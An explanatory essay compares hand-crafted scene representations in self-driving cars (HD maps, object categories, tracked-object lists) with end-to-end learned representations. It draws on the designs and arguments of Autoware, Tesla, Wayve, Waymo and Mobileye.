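# Hand-crafted scene representations in self-driving cars: upkeep, failures and whether they can be dropped

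## Maps, categories and tracked objects in a self-driving car

A self-driving car turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into steering, braking and acceleration. To do this, most systems of the past two decades have kept a description of the road in terms that people designed, such as lanes, crossings, pedestrians and boxes with speeds. This representation is explicit, meaning that a person can read it and check it against the street. The high-definition (HD) map, made before the drive, records road rules and locates lanes, crossings and signals to within centimetres or decimetres. The object taxonomy is the fixed list of categories into which the system sorts what it detects. The tracked-object list gives the category, box, heading and speed of each object currently around the car.

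Engineers disagree about how much of this a car still needs. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) date the shift away from hand-designed stages to 2024 and 2025, when networks trained on recordings from large vehicle fleets began to beat them on performance and passenger comfort. The answer may differ between supervised and driverless cars, because only a supervised car has a person ready to take over if, for example, the map shows a lane that no longer exists.

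### One junction, stage by stage

Suppose a car is driving east at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a junction with traffic lights. A cyclist rides 18 metres ahead, near the right-hand edge of the lane. Further on, a parked van sticks out half a metre into the lane, so the cyclist will have to move left within about two seconds.

A modular pipeline handles this scene with separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, connected by designed interfaces. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a good example because its documentation describes those interfaces explicitly. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* divides the software into sensing, map, localisation, perception, planning, control and vehicle interface.

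Localisation finds the car's position on the map. Plain satellite positioning can be wrong by about 10 metres, according to Autoware's *Localization component design*, which is nearly three lane widths on this street. Matching the current lidar scan against a stored cloud of 3D points cuts the error to about 10 centimetres. The match becomes unreliable in tunnels and open country, where there is little structure to compare, and where snow or building work has changed the surroundings since the survey. A map that is out of date because the road has changed is called stale.

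Detection then finds the objects in a single frame of sensor data and gives each one a position, a shape and a class. By default, Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* does this mainly with a neural network called CenterPoint, which covers 76.8 metres in each direction from the car and keeps only boxes that score at least 0.35. The pipeline therefore already contains a good deal of machine learning, though people designed the format of the network's output. Detection also uses the map to find traffic lights. The software projects the stored position of each light on the route into the camera image, and a second network searches only that region for the lamps.

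Tracking links the boxes across frames, which is how the system tells moving objects from stationary ones (Dal'Col, Oliveira and Santos, 2024, *Joint Perception and Prediction for Autonomous Driving*). Autoware's tracker estimates where each tracked object will be at the time of the new detections, matches tracks with detections and corrects the matched tracks. It then deletes old tracks, starts new ones and publishes the result ten times a second.

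Motion prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Autoware's default predictor uses the map's lanes as a guide. This hardly matters for the van, but it matters a lot for the cyclist, because a path that follows the right-hand edge of the lane runs into the back of the van. A useful forecast has to allow for the cyclist swerving around it.

Planning chooses a trajectory, and control converts it into commands. Here the car would probably slow down and stay behind the cyclist until both are past the van. Autoware's planner receives the objects with their predicted paths, the signal states, the raw points that belong to obstacles, and an occupancy grid from perception. An occupancy grid divides space into small cells and marks each as free or filled, sometimes with a category. Autoware uses its grid to find blind spots, such as the strip of pavement hidden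 by the van, from which a pedestrian could step out.

### What the map, the taxonomy and the list hold

Ordinary digital maps assume a human reader and are accurate to metres, as Zhu, Alrashid and colleagues, in *On the Ecosystem of High-Definition (HD) Maps* (2024), point out, whereas HD maps serve software and are accurate to centimetres. Autoware's *Map component design* separates the point cloud, which serves mostly for localisation, from a "vector map" of lanes and rules. In the vector map every lane must carry its speed limit, right of way and direction of traffic, along with the lights, stop lines and signs that apply to it. Argoverse's *HD Maps*, the documentation of a public research dataset, lists further attributes: the paint on each edge, the types of vehicle that may use the lane, and the identity of the lanes before, after and beside it. With invented numbers, the two formats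 together would give something like this for the junction:

| Map element | Stored attributes |
|---|---|
| Lane 204 (the car's approach) | Left and right edges as 3D lines; broken white paint on the left, none on the right; limit 50 km/h; signal 17 and stop line 9 apply; leads into lanes 205 and 206 |
| Lane 205 (straight on) | Inside the junction; no paint on either edge; follows lane 204; leads into lane 207 |
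| Stop line 9 | A line across lane 204, 42 metres beyond the car's present position |
| Crosswalk 12 | Two edges, each a line between two points |

The road graph records lanes as lines, along with which lane leads into which. Lane 205 is unusual because nothing on the asphalt marks it. Argoverse's *Overview* calls such edges implicit boundaries and describes them as the corridor that a vehicle is likely to follow through an intersection. A camera cannot detect that corridor from painted markings, so a person or a network has to infer it.

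The cyclist gets one label from the taxonomy, "bicycle", with a confidence of, say, 93%. Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* has settings for cars, trucks, buses, trailers, pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects. Waymo's *Motion*, the specification of a public dataset from the robotaxi company, has three classes: vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist. Neither has a class for vans, so the parked van is labelled a vehicle in Waymo's data and a car or a truck in Autoware. The label affects tracking, because Autoware's tracker applies a different motion model to each kind of object. Large vehicles are hard to tell from passenger cars, so it runs the models for both at once.

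The cyclist's row in the tracked-object list might read as follows, in a frame where the car itself is at 100.0 metres east and 50.0 metres north:

| ID | Category | Position (east, north) | Heading | Speed | Length × width × height | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4127 | Bicycle (93%) | 118.0 m, 48.8 m | 0.02 rad | 4.5 m/s | 1.8 × 0.6 × 1.7 m | No |

The heading is an angle from due east, so the cyclist is pointing about one degree to the left of east. Nothing else in the row shows that the cyclist has started to move around the van. Real formats also include estimates of error. For example, *TrackedObjectKinematics*, a message definition for the widely used robotics framework ROS, attaches an uncertainty to position, velocity and acceleration. It also has a flag for cases where the software has detected a car's long axis but not which end is the front.

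The map and the list cover different parts of the scene. Autoware defines the entries in its list as objects that were not in the map when it was made, so the van has its own row even though it is not moving.

### Why engineers chose these forms

One reason is the amount of data, since a camera image contains millions of values and the cyclist's row only about a dozen. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, describe the trajectory as a compact link between perception, prediction and planning. This compactness also shaped research, because it lets a university group work on motion prediction without processing lidar scans. *Argoverse 2* (2023) describes a family of motion-prediction datasets that contain object tracks instead of raw sensor data. Waymo's dataset has 103,354 segments of 20 seconds, about 574 hours of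 driving, and in the standard task a model receives one second of history and forecasts the next eight seconds.

Engineers can also build and test the parts separately. Wang and colleagues trace the modular approach to the DARPA Grand Challenges, American desert races for driverless vehicles that began in 2004, and credit it with making failures easier to understand. If the car passes too close to the cyclist, an engineer can check row 4127 in the log. If the box was in the right place, the fault lies in prediction or planning, and nobody needs to retrain the detector. Autoware's reason for using separate modules is similar but more practical: users can replace one, such as localisation, with their own.

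Explicit objects also make driving rules easier to code. "Leave a bicycle at least 1.5 metres" takes only a short piece of code once the software has identified a bicycle and estimated its distance, but there is no comparable code for raw pixels. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes a library of checks that reject any candidate trajectory that crosses an uncrossable boundary in the map or breaks a traffic-light or crosswalk rule, although the current release does not enable the library by default. The checks work on trajectories from any source, including a neural network, but they need explicit representations of boundaries and crosswalks.

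### Embeddings, end-to-end training and two kinds of test

The alternative to a row with named columns is a learned embedding, a vector of numbers whose meaning comes from training rather than from a designer. An embedding of the cyclist might have a few hundred numbers, none of which is "speed" or "width", though together they may capture both, and perhaps also a glance over the shoulder. The two forms can be used together. Waymo's dataset includes camera data as embeddings from a pre-trained network, alongside the usual tracks and maps, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder in the company's driving system that outputs both objects and embeddings.

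End-to-end training is one way to set those numbers. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data and produces a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how a small change to any internal number would change the output. During training, a program compares the planned path with, for example, the path a good human driver took, and computes a single error from the difference. It then works backwards through the network, from planning to perception, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error. In a classical pipeline, by contrast, the detector is trained to score well at detection, whether or not that improves the driving.

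The term "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system and does not specify what the system contains. Much of the public argument wrongly treats it as a synonym for "no explicit representation". Chen and colleagues stress that an end-to-end system need not be a black box and may produce bounding boxes or lanes as intermediate outputs. Wang and colleagues separate monolithic networks, which have no such outputs, from modular ones, which keep perception, prediction and planning as distinct parts and train them together.

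Testing also comes in two kinds. Open-loop evaluation scores a plan against a recording. If the human driver in the recording waited behind a cyclist and the system plans to overtake, the plan scores poorly, but the recorded cyclist doesn't react. In closed-loop evaluation, the plan changes what happens next. The simulated car pulls out, its sensors get a new view, and the cyclist may brake or wobble. An early error can then grow, or it can be harmless, since a car that drifts by 20 centimetres may steer back. Open-loop tests cost less to run but don't capture either effect.

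### Three things to drop, and four places to drop them from

Proposals to drop hand-crafted representations often treat three separate choices as one. The choices are whether to drop the map made in advance, whether to drop the fixed categories, and whether to stop relying on the object list as the planner's only information about the scene.

The map is the easiest of these representations to separate from the others. Autoware plans to move in steps from hand-coded modules to a single driving network. From the second step onwards, each design has two versions, one with an HD map and one with an ordinary 2D map like those in a satnav. Even the single network can take an HD map as input. Autoware judges the HD version more robust and the 2D version available over a much larger area from the start. Between these options, a car can treat the stored map as a map prior, an input that current sensor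 data can overrule, or it can do online mapping, predicting lanes, crossings and road edges from its sensors while it drives.

A system can also use categories without tracking objects, or the other way around. The occupancy-based systems that Wang and colleagues describe have no list of objects, but they can still assign a class to each filled cell. A tracker that follows an "unknown" object has no useful category for it.

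Autoware's Diffusion Planner is a learned planner that still reads tracked objects and the map. The OnePlanner models, which also run with Autoware, read lidar points, the map, the route and the signals, but no object list. In Autoware's rule-based design, the planner also receives obstacle points and the blind-spot grid, so the object list was never its only view of the scene. In existing code, dropping one representation can still affect other parts of the system. Autoware does not start its prediction module without the vector map, so dropping the map also means losing that module's forecasts.

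The debate is mostly about representations used in the car itself, but engineers also use the same maps and boxes in training, simulation and scoring. In training, they can supply answers that the finished system has to work out for itself. Chen and colleagues cite Roach, an agent that learned to drive in a simulator from a perfect top-down map. Roach then generated examples for a second agent, which learned by imitation using only camera images, so the method needed the map for training but the final driver did not use it.

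The simplest simulators move boxes over a map, which is enough for a planner that takes boxes as input. A system that drives from sensor data needs simulated sensor data, so removing the object list from the car makes the simulator harder to build. Waymo (2026) presents a generative model that produces driving scenes, with lidar-style point clouds, of events as rare as an elephant in the road.

Scoring may be the hardest of the four to do without maps and tracked objects. A program needs the outlines of two objects to count a collision, and it needs lanes and their directions to detect driving on the wrong side. Waymo added valid future routes to its dataset partly so that researchers could compute wrong-way and route-progress scores. Foretellix, a supplier of testing software, takes logs as a list of objects for every moment of the drive. A company that removes the HD map from its cars may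 still have to survey some roads, if only to label its training data and score its tests.

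## The case for replacing them with learned representations

Tesla and the London company Wayve have made the fullest public case for removing hand-crafted representations from the car's decisions. Tesla used to drive with an explicit modular system, which its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, says was much easier to debug. Its current software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is one large network that turns camera video and a few other inputs into the next steering and acceleration command. Elluswamy explained the change in a conference talk, transcribed in CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), and in a post the same week. Wayve has pursued a similar design since 2017, and its chief executive, Alex Kendall, defends it in a November 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

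Some of the arguments for learned representations count against hand-written driving rules more than against hand-crafted descriptions of the road. A company could accept those arguments and still keep its hand-crafted descriptions.

### Judgement that is hard to write as code

When a car approaches an obstacle, braking too early slows the trip, braking too late makes for an uncomfortably hard stop, and the right moment depends on speed and situation. A conventional planner handles this with a cost function, a formula that scores each candidate trajectory. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021), written at the ride-hailing company Lyft, describes how experts write terms for acceleration, distance to other vehicles and traffic rules, then balance the weights by hand. Elluswamy objects that nobody can write down very well what people want from a driver.

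His standard example is a Tesla on a two-way road with a large puddle in its path. Entering the oncoming lane is normally dangerous, so a planner would have a rule against it. A programmer could add a rule to avoid puddles, as Elluswamy says in a February 2026 talk, transcribed in CEO Interviews' *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), but the two rules would then conflict. Someone has to weigh driving through the water against the risk of a head-on collision. That risk depends on whether a car is coming, and a bend might hide one, so the rule must also account for how far ahead the road is visible. In Elluswamy's clip, the view was long and the road empty, and the Tesla went around the puddle through the oncoming lane. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes his name for such choices, "mini-trolley problems", and his claim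 that robots trained on human data learn human values.

I think the puddle is better evidence against rules than against explicit representations.

A learned planner could make the same trade-off from an explicit description that included the puddle's outline and the length of visible road, and Autoware already has a learned planner that reads tracked objects and a map. But someone would have had to think of puddles beforehand. It is unclear what the network has learned. The blogger qwagrox, in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, suggests that it may only steer around large, dark, reflective areas, in which case a sheet of black plastic could have the same effect. Human driving also varies in quality, and some drivers are dangerous by Elluswamy's own account, so the company still has to choose whose driving to copy.

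### An interface that loses information

In a modular system, perception passes its output to planning through an interface that Elluswamy calls ill-defined and lossy. In one clip Elluswamy uses as an example, a Tesla waits for some chickens, including a straggler, to cross the road. In another, an empty Tesla on its way to its owner meets geese that are standing still, so it backs up and goes around them. The birds differ visibly in how they move their legs, but a tracked-object list would probably record both as groups of small, slow objects, if its taxonomy covered birds at all. Elluswamy asks whether a modular team is supposed to build "a chicken leg detector" and then a predictor for chickens.

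Uncertainty also gets lost between the detector and the planner. If the detector gives a 60% probability that a pedestrian is present, the planner needs to account for the 40% chance that there isn't one. Some message formats carry error estimates, but Elluswamy argues in a June 2026 talk, transcribed in CEO Interviews' *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), that passing probabilities through the whole chain works poorly in practice.

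Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) at Wayve made a similar argument earlier in *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*. They considered perception algorithms already good enough and blamed the format of their output. For example, a system with a fixed taxonomy may misclassify a pedestrian walking a bicycle. They add that it is extremely difficult to establish whether any given representation is sufficient for every decision a planner might face.

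Waymo largely agrees, which makes this argument harder to dismiss as marketing. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that one cannot "enumerate a set of variables that are sufficient to be a good driver". But Waymo's system still divides the scene into objects, and training determines what the system records about each one. So the loss of information is a reason to replace hand-picked variables with learned ones, but not necessarily to give up objects or modules.

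### How the driving error reaches the sensors

A conventional detector learns, without any input from the planner, to match boxes that people have drawn around objects in recorded scenes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that the usual accuracy score is therefore about the same for a detector that always reports a phantom car directly ahead as for one that always reports a phantom 30 metres behind, although only the phantom ahead would make the self-driving car brake unnecessarily.

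An example with invented numbers shows what end-to-end training changes. Suppose the car from the junction is approaching the parked van, which sticks out 0.5 metres into the lane, and the cyclist has gone. Another car is in a driveway, 6 metres to the right of the lane. The detector places the van and the car in the driveway 0.4 metres too far to the right, so the van seems to stick out by only 0.1 metres.

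Under squared error, each mistake has a loss of 0.4² = 0.16. The correction is proportional to the derivative of the loss, which is twice the error, or 0.8 (ignoring signs). Training the detector on boxes therefore applies an equally large correction to both mistakes.

Now add a simple planner that moves left by as much as the van sticks out, plus a fixed margin. The human driver in the recording moved 0.5 metres plus the margin. The planner moves only 0.1 metres plus the margin, and passes the van 0.4 metres too close. The driving loss is again 0.16, and its derivative with respect to the planned path is 0.8. To find how much each detection contributed, the program multiplies this by the effect of that detection on the path:

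| Object | Position error | Correction from the box loss | Correction from the driving loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked van | 0.4 m | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Car in the driveway | 0.4 m | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 |

The multiplication continues backwards through the detector, layer by layer, to the layers that process pixels. It cannot pass through a step that is not differentiable, and Jain and colleagues say that in conventional systems that step is planning. With a learned planner, they expect training to find the accuracy that driving needs, replacing a "more arbitrary" demand for boxes accurate to the centimetre. Cheaper sensors might then be good enough.

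The driving error in the example passed through two explicit positions, so the boxes can be kept. Philion and colleagues also weigh detection errors by their consequences while keeping the detector separate. They run a learned planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measure how much its forecasts of the car's own path differ. When this score disagreed with standard ones, human judges agreed with it 79% of the time.

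The zero in the table is a problem too, because the car in the driveway may reverse out tomorrow. The network learns nothing about an object from a frame in which that object doesn't affect the driving. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a related case, in which a perception error changes the estimated cost of passing between two close obstacles but not the final behaviour, so a measure based only on behaviour misses the error.

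A more serious difficulty is that the driving error shows that a command was wrong, but not which part of the scene should have determined it. In Elluswamy's post, translated in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), the input is divided into tokens, which are small image patches and other pieces of data. Seven cameras at 36 frames per second, with 5 million pixels per frame and 25 pixels per patch, produce about 1.5 billion tokens in 30 seconds. Elluswamy puts the total at roughly 2 billion, and the network has to reduce these to two numbers. He warns that it could learn to brake because tree branches are shaking.

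Researchers have found shortcuts of this kind, so a network that receives every pixel of the chicken's legs may not use them. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes models that "drive by inertia", continuing their present motion instead of responding to what the cameras show. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still calls shortcut learning an open challenge for end-to-end driving.

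In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in SparseDrive, a research planner. They removed one detected object at a time from the planner's internal state and recorded how far the planned path moved. They used each object's box, speed and class to judge whether it could physically affect the car. On average, relevant objects moved the path 9.5 times as much as irrelevant ones, but in some frames an irrelevant object moved it as much as a relevant one did. The test used nuScenes, a public dataset with less than six hours of labelled driving, so the result may not carry over to a network trained on data from a large fleet. The test also relied on explicit boxes, so it would be harder to run on a planner without them.

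### The engineering cost of new concepts

A rule-based system needs new terms and weights for each new situation, and Jain and colleagues estimate that moving to a new location can take person-years of retuning. HD maps also need upkeep. A learned system should need only more data, and less of it each time. Kendall says that Wayve drove in over 500 cities in 2025, and that journalists rode in its Nissan test car in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of data to get within 10% of its best performance, and it needed far less for Germany. Elluswamy says that Tesla's first release in China used no Chinese data. These are the companies' own accounts, but they describe the kind of transfer we would expect if the argument is right.

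Learned representations shift much of the work to choosing data. Tesla's fleet generates about 500 years of driving a day, most of it dull, so the company uses programmed triggers and small networks to pick out particular scenarios, such as a school bus or a fire engine. Someone at Tesla still has to think of each scenario, but then only has to find examples of it, without also designing a data format and writing rules for that format.

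Local rules are also a problem for learned systems. Kendall reports that safety and comfort transfer well between countries, but road signs, navigation and driving cultures cause more trouble. Wayve's system learned to turn right at red lights in the United States and then had to learn not to in Germany. In a rule-based planner, changing one setting could be enough.

### The bitter lesson

Elluswamy also appeals to the history of AI. Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods which build in human knowledge. Chess programs based on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed about 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision went through similar changes. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge always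 helps at first, then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from larger-scale search and learning. His list of things that designers should stop building in includes space, objects and multiple agents, which nearly describes the tracked-object list. Elluswamy similarly claims that modular driving systems are easier to debug but have limited room to improve.

The essay describes a pattern but gives no timetable, so a company that has to put cars on the road this year may reasonably want the short-term help that Sutton concedes. Sutton also writes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", though he thinks they usually do in practice. In Understanding AI's article, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov prefers a few large components and says there is no consensus on whether a single one would be better.

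Driving also differs from chess and Go, where a program can practise in an exact copy of the game. Kendall says building a perfect driving simulator would amount to solving self-driving, so nobody can start by assuming one exists. He believes the current approach would reach full autonomy with unlimited data, but calls that economically and technically infeasible.

Computing power in the car is also limited, and Tesla's network has to issue 36 commands a second on the car's own chips. Elluswamy says a single network has the advantage of predictable timing, because conventional code with many branches can take longer in some scenes than in others. The advantage shrinks when the network writes out its reasoning, which he says takes too long to do for every decision.

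The driver-assistance supplier Mobileye doubts that scale alone will make such systems safe enough. Its *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving* argues that each tenfold increase in the time between failures is harder than the last, and puts that time at about one hour in a Tesla demonstration. That figure is out of date, since by June 2026 Tesla was running robotaxis without anyone in the driver's seat in Austin, Houston and Dallas. But the argument about diminishing returns doesn't depend on it. Only long-run failure rates can show whether scale is enough.

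### What Tesla and Wayve keep

Neither company has removed every human-designed element. Tesla's network takes in navigation maps and the route for the next few miles, though not HD maps. It can also output objects, traffic lights, road boundaries, 3D occupancy and a 3D reconstruction of the scene, which takes about 220 milliseconds to produce. If a car parks too close to a white car, engineers can use these outputs to check whether the network misjudged the white car's shape or position. Elluswamy says the outputs can also help the network learn the right commands, and that Tesla can detach them when the car is driving. Tesla's simulator can also run explicit collision checks.

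These side outputs are weaker evidence than the boxes in a modular pipeline, because those boxes are part of the planner's input. A side output can be correct while the steering depends on something else. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) found this in driving models that write out their reasoning, where the plan relied on a shortcut in the text input instead of the correct reasoning.

Wayve keeps some conventional engineering around its network. Hawke and colleagues considered classical control still very effective for following a trajectory. They also proposed interpretable safeguards against specific failures, and a simpler system to stop the car safely when the network had no clear decision. Kendall now says that the architecture must be "safe by design", since adding data will not by itself eliminate hallucinations. Yet he rejects hybrids of rule-based and learned systems, which he says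 often combine the worst of both.

It is unclear from Wayve's publications how the company reconciles these positions. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's architecture diagram but found no details of how it works. A 2024 Wayve blog post mentions an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem that has its own learned representations and can take in data from additional sensors. If the two are the same, the safeguard may itself be largely learned. When Wayve began offering rides through Uber in London, a licensed driver stayed in the car to supervise, according to IoT Insider.

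## The case for keeping them beside learned representations

Waymo's driverless robotaxis still use an HD map, and their driving system still outputs objects and lanes, even though the company accepts much of the case against hand-picked variables. In an August 2026 post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, Waymo dismisses as "modular spaghetti" the industry's early designs, which had separate modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. It now prefers a few large networks. Mobileye and General Motors defend similar mixtures of learned and hand-crafted representations.

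### Waymo's model, part by part

Waymo (2024) named its design the Waymo Foundation Model, and a post of December 2025 describes three parts.

Waymo's sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time and outputs objects, semantic labels and embeddings. For a cyclist glancing over their shoulder at a junction, it would output a box with a category, plus an embedding, a set of learned numbers that might also capture the glance. Waymo built the encoder to be fast and accurate. Waymo's Dolgov gave Understanding AI the example of something appearing from behind a parked car, when milliseconds matter.

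The second part is a vision-language model (VLM), a network that handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data so that it could draw on general knowledge in rare scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lane beside it may be clear, and a system that only measures free space might drive past. The VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo considers VLMs too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging positions to drive on their own.

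Both parts feed the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, produces a high-definition map, and generates trajectories for the car and signals for checking them. During training, the driving error passes back from the decoder into both parts. Dolgov told the podcast Cheeky Pint that Waymo does not force the information "through some narrow funnel" between encoder and decoder. This answers much of Elluswamy's complaint about lossy interfaces, because a detail that the object list has no field for can still reach the decoder in an embedding.

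The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo uses it to train smaller models, a process called distillation. The onboard version has the same structure as the full model.

### Three uses for objects and lanes

Waymo says it keeps explicit outputs alongside the learned embeddings to check the car's plans, run simulations efficiently, and provide feedback for training and scoring.

A separate onboard validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from following it. Waymo calls this layer independent but has not explained whether it has its own perception. If it relied on objects detected by the encoder, it would also miss any pedestrian the encoder missed.

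According to Dolgov, watching human drivers isn't enough to train a driverless car. The system also has to practise in closed-loop simulation through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. Dolgov calls it incredibly inefficient to run all of that practice from pixels. Fifty objects with a dozen values each come to 600 numbers, whereas the seven 5-megapixel cameras in Elluswamy's example produce 35 million pixels for the same instant. Waymo can run simulations on the compact description and generate camera and lidar data from it when needed. However, practice on boxes alone contains none of the detail that the embeddings were supposed to preserve, and Dolgov accepts that Waymo needs both kinds of simulation.

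Waymo gets feedback from the Critic, its name for a set of models that detect poor driving in logs and simulations. Explicit objects and lanes make it easier to define a reward and to score a test.

Only the first of these uses clearly requires the car to represent objects explicitly while driving. The Critic runs off the car, as do Tesla's collision checks. Simulation is an intermediate case, because the onboard planner can train on boxes only if it is designed to take them as input.

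Dolgov also argues more broadly that some human concepts are correct, because the world does contain objects, roads, signs and speed limits. He calls such representations insufficient but "not generality limiting", meaning they don't restrict what the system can learn as long as embeddings supply the rest. Sutton's history of AI is mostly about built-in knowledge that ended up limiting a system, so it may not apply to Dolgov's design. That design still uses computing power and engineering time that could go towards scaling a simpler one.

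### The map as one more input

Waymo uses its HD map as a prior, describing it as "another input—like our sensors" that works as a kind of memory. The company says the map helps most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and frees the onboard computer to process whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo also uses the map to start validating its system in a new area, so that riders can have driverless service from the first trip.

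Suppose snow covers a junction. The cameras detect no stop line, but the stored map places one 42 metres ahead, so the car can stop in the right place. If road workers had removed the line the week before, the cameras would still detect nothing, but the map would be wrong. A system that treats the map as one input among several has to use other evidence to tell these cases apart, and Waymo gives no details of how its cars do this.

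Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that "just pure end-to-end systems", which lack this structure, "are not able to meet our safety bar." Waymo has some experience with this approach through its research model EMMA, published in 2024, which was built on Gemini and turned camera images directly into trajectories, among other outputs. Dolgov says the approach drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions and might be good enough for a driver-assistance product, but is orders of magnitude short of what a driverless car needs.

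But EMMA is a limited test because it reasoned poorly about space and needed a lot of computing power. A network designed for speed and trained on Tesla's fleet data might do much better. Waymo's two posts don't compare the same car with and without its objects or its map. More than 200 million driverless miles are good evidence that the combination works, but they don't show which parts it needs. The design also changed over those miles. Phil Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that a robotaxi rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle" and that its earlier safety data would not carry over.

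### Mobileye's argument from rare cases

In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), Mobileye co-founder Amnon Shashua and his colleague Shai Shalev-Shwartz defend "compound" systems, which combine several learned and hand-written parts. Their theory of why structure should help starts from the two sources of error in any learned system, bias and variance.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept some bias from what they call the "sensing state", an explicit description of road users, lanes and obstacles, in exchange for lower variance. Bias is the error that remains however much data a system gets, because the system cannot represent the right answer. For example, a planner that reads only bounding boxes cannot respond to a cyclist's glance. Variance is the error that comes from learning from a limited sample, and more data reduces it. A planner that reads every pixel can use the glance, but it may also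 learn to brake for shaking branches because they happened to coincide with braking in its training recordings. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz add that an end-to-end network has bias too, because it must fit on the car's computer, and that a compound system can include a part that bypasses the sensing state.

Their main example is an unusual farm vehicle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one appears somewhere in view every 1,000 hours but directly ahead only once every 100,000. A million hours of driving would then contain 1,000 examples for training a detector, but the vehicle would affect steering or braking in only 10 of them. The driving loss would give no correction for the other 990, as with the car in the driveway earlier. A loss on boxes lets the network learn from all 1,000.

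Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, turned this into a formal argument. To tell whether a system fails once in a million cases or twice, someone has to observe it in something like a million cases. But a failure in a modular system may require several things to go wrong together:

P(failure) = P(vehicle in a dangerous position) × P(detector misses it, given that position)

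If detectors miss vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than vehicles in general, engineers can separately measure how likely a vehicle is to be in a dangerous position and how likely a detector is to miss a vehicle, then multiply the two probabilities. The reason for assuming this is that dangerous vehicles are close and rare types are more often at the roadside. Adding a radar that must also miss the vehicle lowers the result again. With three events of about one in a million each, and only slight dependence between them, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small for anyone to confirm by watching whole systems drive.

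The multiplication is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If a camera and a radar each miss a vehicle once in a million cases, and the misses are independent, both miss it once in a trillion. If whatever makes the camera miss also makes a radar miss 1,000 times as likely, both miss it once in a billion. The assumption about the roadside doesn't hold for every hazard either. The central example in *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) is a motorcycle rider lying in the road, and the roadside provides few extra examples of that.

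The proof also has a leftover term for failures that occur when every module works correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate it with a burst tyre and assume it is near zero. But the term also includes failures where the planner misjudges Elluswamy's chickens because their boxes, though correctly detected, omit their legs. The proof therefore relies on the assumption that the sensing state loses almost nothing important, which Tesla and Wayve deny.

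### Can more data do the same job?

Without built-in structure, more data is the only way to reduce variance. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz put Mobileye's target for driving without supervision at 10 million hours between failures. They imagine a car that averages 1 million hours between failures and still has 1,000 kinds of failure, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per hour. Reaching the target means fixing 900 of them. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would meet about one failure a day, so they estimate that this would take three years.

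That estimate is too low on their own assumptions, because new failures become harder to find as fixes accumulate. Allowing for this raises it to a little over six years. But Tesla's fleet generates 500 years of driving each day, or about 4.4 million hours, which would cut the wait to about 17 months. Both figures assume that each fix works the first time and breaks nothing else. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz acknowledge that nobody knows how rare failures are distributed.

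Their newer argument is about the quality of the training signal. A driver can often pass an obstacle on either side, but a recording shows only one choice. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses a small network that learns from many such ambiguous scenes and a few unambiguous ones. Even after the network has learned that both choices are equally good, each recording pushes it slightly towards one of them.

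Over T training steps, a rare case with probability p pushes the network consistently in one direction, by an amount proportional to p × T. The random pushes from common scenes partly cancel and grow only as √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows as p × √(T × d). The network needs at least about 1/(d × p²) steps to learn the rare case, so a case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps.

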